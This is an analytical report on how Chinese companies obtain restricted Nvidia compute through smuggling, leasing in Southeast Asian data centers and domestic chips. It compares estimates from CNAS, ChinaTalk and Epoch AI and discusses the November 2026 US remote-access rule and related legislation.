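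Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is more questionable because it assumes that their errors are independent and partly cancel out. Both estimates use some of the same cases and much of the same journalism, and Epoch AI notes that some of the chips its sources saw on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Even 290,000 is more than 60% of the 463,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had bought legally from abroad.

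### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS had earlier estimated smuggling for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 chips. It simulated its two pathways, using reported cases to set the number of front companies and the size of their orders. It thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips provided a median of 10% of the training capacity China added that year and 6% of the inference capacity. The share is larger for training because the main legal alternative, the H20, was less suited to training than to inference.

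ChinaTalk simulated 2025 in a similar way and got 312,000 H100e. The estimate had been 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment, so that one case raised it by 30%. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
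| 2025, H100e | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

ChinaTalk's total for the two years is 452,000 H100e, which includes CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 and counts each of those chips as a full H100. CNAS assumed that about a third of them were A100s, each equivalent to less than a third of an H100. Using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure would lower the total to about 415,000 H100e.

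Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54% higher in H100e. The gap is larger in H100e mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment and the reporting on sales in China are both evidence that Blackwells made up a large share.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, so their agreement should not add much confidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its resale method and several of its ranges from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, Epoch AI's resale estimate has the same error.

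### The H20 ban as a natural experiment

Between April and July 2025, Chinese companies could not buy the H20, which had been their main legal source of American compute. In principle this is a natural experiment, in which one thing changes and researchers can observe what follows. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China during those three months. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth.

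Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Before the ban, Chinese companies had bought an average of about 300,000 H20s per quarter, equal to 45,000 H100e. If the ban had caused all of this smuggling, the smuggled chips would have replaced nearly everything the ban blocked when measured in H100e, but only about 12% when measured in memory bandwidth, which made the H20 useful. Buyers lost a lot of inference capacity and got far fewer chips, though these are very good at training.

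But the ban surely did not cause all of it. Smugglers were already busy in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in about 52,000 H100e in the last quarter of that year, more than the newspaper found during the ban. The two numbers are not really comparable, since Epoch AI's is a modeled total and the newspaper's is a minimum that reporters could document. Still, the $1 billion does not by itself show that smuggling increased.

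Epoch AI's total for 2025 is three times its total for 2024, but its resale model can't be used to test whether the ban increased sales. The model already assumes, based on the *Financial Times* report, that the biggest dealers sold more during the ban.

Other things changed at the same time. Nvidia was shipping Blackwell chips in large numbers by 2025, so smugglers had a better product to sell. The chip most in demand during the ban was the B200, which Chinese companies could not buy legally before the ban either. Prosecutors say Supermicro servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 through a scheme that began a year and a half before the ban. Some of those servers may be part of the $1 billion. In May the US government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it the planned caps on sales to several transit countries.

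Better evidence comes from July, when the US government promised licenses for the H20 and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. That would be expected if some buyers had turned to smugglers because they could not get H20s. Chinese regulators then discouraged H20 purchases, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling picked up again. The H20 ban probably increased smuggling, but nobody has a sound estimate of how much.

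### The smuggler's choice

Smuggling pays when the price premium in China exceeds the expected loss from getting caught. Suppose a server costs 1 outside China and sells for m inside it. Customs officers seize it with probability q. Investigators later trace the deal with probability d and impose a penalty of f times the server's cost. Ignoring transport and bribes, the smuggler expects a profit if

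(1 − q) × m − 1 > d × f

Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, servers that would normally cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, the markup was smaller, from $180 million to $230 million.

| Resale price (m) | Share of shipments that customs must seize to remove the profit, with no other penalty |
|---|---|
| 1.28 | 22% |
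| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |

Customs services rarely intercept as much as a third of any illicit trade, so deterrence has to come mostly from penalties. If investigators trace a quarter of all deals and the penalty is twice the value of the goods, the expected penalty is half the goods' value, just enough to offset a 50% markup.

In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China. Applied Materials is large enough to pay, but a shell company may have no assets by the time investigators find it, and its owners may live where US prosecutors can't reach them. Of the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that Gerut counts over the year to May 2026, about $347 million came from Applied Materials and Cadence, a maker of chip design software.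 Neither case involved smuggled AI chips. The threat of prison probably matters more than fines to the people who run smuggling schemes.

Enforcement also raises the premium, because smuggled chips become scarcer when customs officers stop more shipments, and the higher price attracts new smugglers. The cost of alternatives, such as permitted chips, Huawei's chips or compute rented abroad, limits the price, so a government that closes those channels makes smuggling more profitable. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled systems, which lowers the price buyers will pay, though how much depends on whether other engineers can repair them.

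The asking price of an H200 server in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, to roughly four times what its eight chips would cost under license. The incentive to smuggle is therefore much stronger than in 2025. But if smugglers could bring in as many servers as they liked, competition would have kept the price down. So the high price is also a sign that the restrictions, including China's own limits on imports, are working to some extent.

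CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice the Bureau's $55 million yearly budget for enforcing export controls. Congress has since given the Bureau another $44 million, and the administration has requested $450 million in total for fiscal year 2027, which would double the number of staff working on export controls.

More inspectors and better information would both raise d. CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. Nvidia has since developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips. If such a tool worked reliably on every server, smugglers could no longer hide a shipment by showing inspectors dummy servers.

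### Malaysia's trade figures and permit rule

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Every shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. Economists call comparing these records the mirror-trade method. A smuggler has more reason to hide a server from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs, because the US ban does not apply to importing it into China. Smuggling should therefore show up as Chinese imports with no matching Malaysian exports.

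In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would amount to roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, depending on whether the values reflect resale prices or manufacturers' prices. That is about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, which is plausible for one important route.

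Such gaps also have innocent causes. Importers often record the country of manufacture, while exporters record the destination. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong may therefore appear in China as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia as an export to Hong Kong. Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not count as exports at all. The two customs services may classify the same machine differently, and import values usually include freight and insurance. These differences could account for much of the gap, and many servers contain no restricted chips, but a sixfold difference is large enough to justify an investigation.

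Rising shipments into Malaysia are even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems there in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier. But Malaysia was building data centers quickly, with about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity and another 3 under development, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Buyers were also hurrying to take delivery before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

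Until mid-2025 Malaysian law did not treat Nvidia servers as controlled goods, so customs officers had little basis for stopping them. Later that year, under American pressure, Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting US-made AI chips or moving them through the country, but smugglers kept using the route. On June 5, 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers, worth S$16.7 million, declared as "computer components," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On October 15 they found another 30, worth $12.2 million, declared as electric components. Officials linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

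At eight chips each, the 102 servers would hold about 800 chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, so the two seizures amount to about 0.3% of a year's smuggling, far below the third that officers would have to seize to make a 50% markup unprofitable. The seizures don't show whether the rule has reduced smuggling, because they would rise both if smugglers sent more chips and if customs officers searched better. Some smugglers may have switched routes. The Straits Times has also reported that Taiwan suspects chips are reaching China through Japan.

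### Prosecutions and testimony

Prosecutors have become much more active. The US Departments of Commerce and Justice said in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, that they had charged 17 people in six investigations involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars since the Trump administration took office. Singapore has charged several people since early 2025 in a case involving servers worth $390 million. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people with illegally selling 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure," according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). He is the first Nvidia employee known to have faced such charges.

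The Supermicro case has produced the most important conviction so far. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many of the servers reached China. More evidence on that may emerge at the trial of Liaw, the co-founder, which the court has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

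The new cases affect estimates like Epoch AI's in two opposite ways. They add to the total of known smuggling, but they also suggest that investigators are finding a larger share of all smuggling, in which case estimates should multiply the known total by a smaller factor. Most investigations take years, so the 2026 cases mainly concern chips diverted from legal supply in 2024 and 2025, and the public record still contains almost nothing about smuggling that took place in 2026.

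Nvidia had long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On December 3, 2026, CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into the country, the first time he had acknowledged this in public, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. He gave no estimate of how many had reached China. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that several senators want to subpoena Nvidia's board, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the export controls, is due to appear before the committee on December 17.

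## Renting restricted chips in data centers outside China

A developer in Beijing can use a restricted chip without importing it by renting the chip in a Malaysian data center, sending training data there and downloading the finished model. Customs officers have nothing to seize, and until November 2026 such a deal was usually legal under US law.

### Why the rules covered shipping but not renting

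US export controls apply to exports, which the Bureau of Industry and Security long took to mean an item, such as a machine or a copy of a program, changing hands or crossing a border. In January 2009, the Bureau concluded that a company providing computing capacity "would not be the 'exporter'" of what its customers make with it and download, according to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins. In 2014, the Bureau added that customers could use software on a remote server without a license as long as they didn't download it.

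The law firm stresses that these opinions addressed particular facts and were not a full set of rules for cloud computing. But a developer that rents chips in Malaysia closely fits the 2009 opinion, because it never receives the chips and downloads only a model it made itself. The Bureau left this position in place when it restricted AI chips in 2022.

Some related transactions did need a license, including selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad and training AI for certain military or intelligence purposes, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. Neither requirement covered ordinary commercial training on chips owned by a non-Chinese company.

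The Bureau could have acted sooner by attaching conditions to chip exports, such as barring the buyer from serving Chinese customers. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that the Bureau had this authority but had not used it. For exports to Malaysia, it would first have had to introduce a license requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted overseas leasing, but the government dropped it in May 2025.

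### How a lease works

Suppose a Chinese developer wants 8,000 Nvidia B200s. A data center company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent buys and installs 1,000 servers that hold them. The developer or its Singapore subsidiary leases the servers. The developer's engineers log in from Beijing, upload the data, train the model and download the weights. If the subsidiary had bought the same servers for the same building, the seller would have needed a US license, even though the developer would have received the same compute.

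The developer can then run the model in China on Chinese-made chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* describes this division of work as increasingly common, except that private data can't leave China. Training on Chinese users' data therefore has to happen there, even if the developer trained the original model abroad.

In the model with two kinds of chip, a rented B200 adds to the developer's stock of restricted chips, as a smuggled one would, but only until the lease ends. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Leases that long cover most of a chip's useful life, which narrows the difference between renting and owning unless a government ends them early.

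### The known cases

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models, Qwen and Doubao, in Southeast Asian data centers leased from non-Chinese operators. Accounts of the report differ on which chips the companies used. Tom's Hardware describes high-end Nvidia chips, while Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) mentions H20s. High-end chips seem more likely for most of the training, because an operator in Malaysia could legally buy much better chips than the H20.

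Operators in Singapore told the newspaper that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20. This is some evidence that the restriction pushed buyers toward renting. But the end of the AI Diffusion Rule a month later gave customers a second reason to sign leases.

ByteDance's arrangements appear to be the largest. It has a cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that it was also getting Nvidia chips through a company called Aolani Cloud. ChinaTalk calls the Johor cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute.

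Two smaller cases have firmer numbers. Tan cites a November 2025 report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so Tencent's deal covers about 34,000 H100e. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, they would equal about 5,200 H100e.

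Tan argues that INF Tech had enough chips to adjust a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may be right for the largest models of 2026, but INF Tech's chips have about two and a half times the combined peak arithmetic speed of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. At the same efficiency, they could repeat V3's final 57-day training run in a little over three weeks.

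### How much compute Chinese companies rent

No cloud provider publishes the share of its chips that serves Chinese customers, so researchers must estimate it from individual deals. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each large cluster that it knew Chinese companies were using in Southeast Asia. It did the same for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports. It then multiplied the total by an uncertain factor to account for undiscovered leases. The simulation gave a median of 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

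That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for any other channel, including Chinese-made chips, but it is also the estimate in which ChinaTalk has the least confidence. The factor for undiscovered leases, like the detection rate in smuggling estimates, measures something nobody can observe. ChinaTalk knows least about smaller cloud companies. Many of them have reportedly had persistent requests from Chinese customers, but it is unknown how many agreed.

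*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound starts with all advanced AI compute sold worldwide and subtracts what Chinese customers could not be renting.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
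| Without the compute that US frontier developers use | 11 million |
| After a closer look at Nvidia's remaining customers | 9 million |

The upper bound of 9 million would require Chinese companies to be renting every available chip in the world, so it doesn't help much in estimating the real amount. King's lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from leases that journalists have confirmed. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this lower bound if the reports are accurate.

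The 670,000 figure leaves out leases that no journalist has found, so it seems odd to treat it as the most likely total. If it is exactly right for known leases, ChinaTalk's median implies that journalists have found about two thirds of all rented compute. That is a high share for private contracts, although a cluster of tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide. However, some of the reported capacity may not be running yet. King writes that Chinese companies are renting, "or will be renting," a sizable amount in Malaysia.

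King also calculates that a million rented H100e would raise China's compute by at least 80%. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e inside China, which would make the increase 56%. King must be starting from a smaller stock, at most about 1.3 million, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

Neither estimate shows how much of the rented compute counts as leakage. ByteDance has users worldwide through TikTok, so it would want data centers outside China even if it could buy any chip. If a quarter of ChinaTalk's total would have existed anyway, the controls account for about 770,000 H100e of it. The estimates also don't separate frontier training from serving users or recommending videos. A chip may be counted twice, once as rented in Southeast Asia and once as smuggled into China, if a company such as Megaspeed secretly shipped chips it was supposed to be renting out.

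### Whether network delay prevents training

ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between two places. If so, the largest source of compute in ChinaTalk's account would matter little for frontier training. But ChinaTalk seems to confuse the distance between the engineers and the chips with the distance between the chips themselves.

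Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Johor, a distance that light in an optical fiber covers in about 22 milliseconds. Even over an indirect cable route, a command and its reply should take only a fraction of a second, a delay that an engineer starting a two-month training run will hardly notice. The chips exchange data constantly during the run, but if they are all in Johor, none of that data has to travel to China.

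The files that have to move are small enough to send over a network. V3's training text came to 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to Malaysia in about 13 hours and return the finished model, at one byte per weight, in 9 minutes. Images and video take up far more space. If the connection is too slow or too closely watched, a company can carry the data by hand. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives.

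Distance matters more if a developer trains one model across several sites. In ordinary training, the sites would have to combine their adjustments to the weights at every step. For a model of V3's size, that means sending about 1.3 terabytes each way, which takes nearly two minutes at 100 gigabits per second. DeepSeek's cluster completed a whole step in about 20 seconds. The main constraint is the connection's bandwidth, and an extra tenth of a second of delay would make almost no difference.

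So a million H100e spread over Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and other countries can't work as one cluster, but a single lease can still be large enough for serious training. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, if they are all in one place, have about 17 times the peak arithmetic speed of the V3 cluster. Scattered sites are still useful for reinforcement learning. A reader of ChinaTalk's article also objected to the latency claim, and suggested that China's limits on exporting user data are the bigger barrier. The reports about Qwen and Doubao support the objection, since they describe the kind of training that latency was supposed to prevent.

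### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, controls advanced chips according to what their owners do with them (an "end-use control"). It does not redefine renting as an export. Anyone who exports the chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The requirement also applies when the data center provides the compute through a middleman. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so it may still approve some leases.

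The control also applies if the use of the chips changes later. Suppose a Thai company bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and decides in 2027 to rent 2,000 of them to Alibaba. The company needs a US license for the new use, even though the chips don't move. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the company had no part in the original export. The company also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a little American content.

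Data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." Operators that plan to buy Nvidia's next chips have good reason to take this threat seriously, but it may worry an operator with a full building and a seven-year lease less. Existing leases can continue until the deadline, so it is too early to tell whether the rule reduces renting.

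The agency calls the control "a logical extension" of the license requirement for sending advanced chips to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. It is concerned that these companies could use rented compute to train and run models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because it believes they don't pose the same threat.

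That exemption can fail the way earmarked aid does. ByteDance needs a lot of compute to recommend videos. If it rents exempt chips in Malaysia for this work, it can move its own chips from recommendations to training. How much this matters depends on how many chips suitable for training ByteDance now uses for recommendation work that it could move abroad. Chinese data rules may keep much of the work for Chinese users in China.

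The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the end-use control, so Oracle could bring chips into Johor without the new country license but would still need a license to provide ByteDance with significant compute for training.

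The Bureau says these five countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for this. According to 황, an earlier list had seven countries, including Norway and South Africa. Tencent's Japanese provider doesn't need the country license, but it is subject to the end-use control, which applies everywhere.

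### How much compute stays below the threshold

"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, the total TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the limit is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The table compares this limit with larger clusters, including Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s.

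| Cluster | Aggregate TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 cluster: 2,048 H800s | 32 | 2.7 |
| INF Tech's lease: 2,300 Blackwells, counted as B200s | 83 | 7 |
| Tencent's lease: 15,000 B200s | 540 | 45 |
| Colossus in 2024: 100,000 H100s | 1,583 | 132 |

A Chinese company renting just under the limit would have less than 1% of the compute xAI had in one cluster two years earlier. That is too little to compete at the frontier but still useful. At DeepSeek's efficiency, V3's final training would take about five months on 758 H100s. The same chips would be enough, with room to spare, for a smaller model or a long series of experiments.

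A developer might try to avoid the limit by renting a little compute in many places. The rule partly addresses this by adding up the compute in "linked data centers," which share resources and operate as one over a network, so an operator can't escape the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider keeping compute for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

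Counting linked sites together works less well when the sites belong to different companies. Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated providers, 14,000 in all. The developer could not easily pretrain one large model on them, but it could use each site to generate attempts for reinforcement learning and collect the results. Its software might make the 20 sites "linked," but each provider might not know about the other 19.

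Lawyers also describe the threshold in different ways. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to compute provided to "an entity," while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies." Ten Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would all be under the limit if it applied to each separately, but together they would have more than six times the limit. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up compute to be key issues.

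### Knowing who the customer is

A license requirement that depends on the seller's knowledge is limited by the information the seller has. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the requirement by not asking. The new rule also calls for "robust due diligence" on customers' ownership. But a chip exporter has to judge how a data center will be used before it opens, and the operator may not find its largest customer until a year later.

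Customers can also mislead operators. Tan lists several ways to do this, including shell companies that hide the real owner and private networks that disguise a user's location. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly for privacy, though they have the technical ability. An operator would have to look at the work to tell whether a customer is running an exempt recommender system or training a language model.

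Companies may also be able to get around the ownership test. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba clearly counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China, but a company with no Chinese parent may not count if its Chinese founders have moved its headquarters to Singapore, even if the same engineers do the same work in Beijing. A middleman with a Singaporean parent could also sign the lease and resell the compute. The rule covers such indirect supply, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers the resale.

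The Bureau of Industry and Security will have to check all this with a staff that already struggles to enforce the hardware controls, according to Government Accountability Office reviews that Tan cites. Its commitment to the rule is also uncertain. The Bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unheard of. A few days earlier, Axios had reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding up stricter enforcement that President Trump had ordered.

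Help from host governments would improve enforcement, since they can inspect buildings and company records that American officials can't. The US government has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia's trade minister responded that data centers should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips. But a government that enforces the rule strictly will bear some of the economic cost itself. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand at both existing and new sites (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026).

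Despite these doubts, the rule should be hardest to evade for the large leases that matter most for pretraining. An operator that rents 30,000 B200s in one building to one customer knows that the customer is unusual, and so do its lenders, its power company and probably Nvidia. The leases that journalists have found are also of this kind. Small leases are easier to disguise but less useful for training a frontier model from scratch.

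### Data centers in the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens, although much less information is available about it than about rentals in Southeast Asia. The November rule leaves most of this channel open because it applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, not to chips sold to American data centers.

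The rule could lose part of its effect if Chinese companies rent from American data centers instead. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this. Chinese companies have so far seemed to prefer third countries, probably because the US government can monitor them more easily on its own territory, but a company that loses its lease in Johor may accept the risk of being monitored.

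The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau authority over both kinds of rental. The Bureau could require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network and the Commerce Secretary has determined that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill sets no limits itself, so the Bureau would still have to write rules specifying which chips, customers and uses need a license.

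The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins reported in March that the bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, along with a similar bipartisan Senate bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

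The bill still matters after the November rule because it would give rental controls a firmer legal basis. One of its sponsors, Senator Dave McCormick, said the Bureau had no authority to require a license for remote access. The rule avoids that problem by regulating the chips, but it then has to treat a new customer as a new use of hardware that hasn't moved. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier leases "contestable," and a company that lost a valuable contract might well challenge them.

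### The argument over cloud controls

Supporters of controls on renting argue mainly that it makes little sense to stop Tencent from buying a single B200 if it can rent 15,000. The US government has also used its power over chip licenses to help secure Chinese rare earths, and Tan argues that those licenses are worth less to China if its companies can rent better chips elsewhere. Supporters also fear that American compute will help Chinese developers catch up with American ones. Nvidia replies that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

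Opponents answer that renting is the easiest channel to close later. The US government can cut off access to a rented chip in a crisis, but it can't take back a chip sold to a Chinese company. Tan notes that the government can use the threat of a cutoff only once, and might gain little by using it early. But Chinese companies would keep the models they train in the meantime, because nobody can take back weights that a developer has downloaded.

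Another objection is that American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI by watching how companies use the cloud. US law lets them collect information on foreigners from American providers. This is a reasonable argument for letting Chinese companies rent from Oracle or Microsoft, but it is much weaker for a Malaysian company's data center, where American agencies have less legal authority. The argument also depends on Chinese developers doing sensitive work where they expect to be watched.

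Retaliation is a more serious concern. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response and partly because of tariffs. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry needs. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. A control on renting could restart that dispute, which would harm industries that have nothing to do with AI.

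Tan also reports a fear that strict checks will push data centers in Southeast Asia toward Chinese chips. This seems unlikely to happen soon, because Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet demand at home. If it did happen, Chinese developers could rent chips in Malaysia that US rules on American hardware wouldn't cover.

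## How much restricted compute is replaced in total

Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e of compute around the end of 2025, according to a count ChinaTalk published in April 2026. They rented more than a third of it abroad.

| Channel | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
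| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The range for the total is probably too wide. ChinaTalk seems to have added the four low ends and the four high ends separately, which is right only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

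SemiAnalysis thinks that smuggling is much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, based partly on private data. If that figure is the power the servers draw, it implies about a million H100s at Epoch AI's estimate of 1,472 watts per H100, or more H100e if many of the chips are Blackwells. That is over twice ChinaTalk's figure, but SemiAnalysis was writing in December 2026, so its total may include another year of smuggling.

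A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second, almost exactly what an H100 does with 16-bit numbers. The official total would therefore be about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, and half that if it refers to 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's three channels inside China add up to 1.8 million, so the official figure is compatible with ChinaTalk's count only if it refers to 16-bit operations.

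### Estimating the total from demand

A second ChinaTalk writer made a demand-side estimate of how many chips Chinese companies would need for the work they do with AI. The two writers compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

1. Inference for chatbots, business customers, video generation, recommendations, surveillance and so on would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The writer assumes that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, so this takes about 431,000.
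2. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. That would be enough for about 70 runs like V3's, even after raising DeepSeek's published figure by half, as the writer does because he suspects that Chinese developers underreport. He assumes that a training chip works four months a year at 80% utilization, or 2,336 hours, so this takes about 128,000 H100e.
3. Together that makes about 558,000. The writer assumes that 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and 558,000 divided by 0.2 is 2.8 million.

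Much of the first step is guesswork. For the largest item, 50,000 H100e for business customers, the writer estimated American demand and assumed Chinese demand was 40% of it. He is least confident in the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

The last step matters far more because it multiplies the earlier result by five. At 10% utilization the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The writer chose 20% based on conversations and commonly proposed values, but 15% or 25% would have been about as easy to defend. Those values would have given 3.7 or 2.2 million, and the two articles would have disagreed.

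The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because it divides 558,000 by 0.2, and the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or idle between training runs. If 20% of all chips are working at a given moment, the calculation should divide only the working chips by 0.2. There are 237,000 of these for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training, so the total would be only 1.4 million chips.

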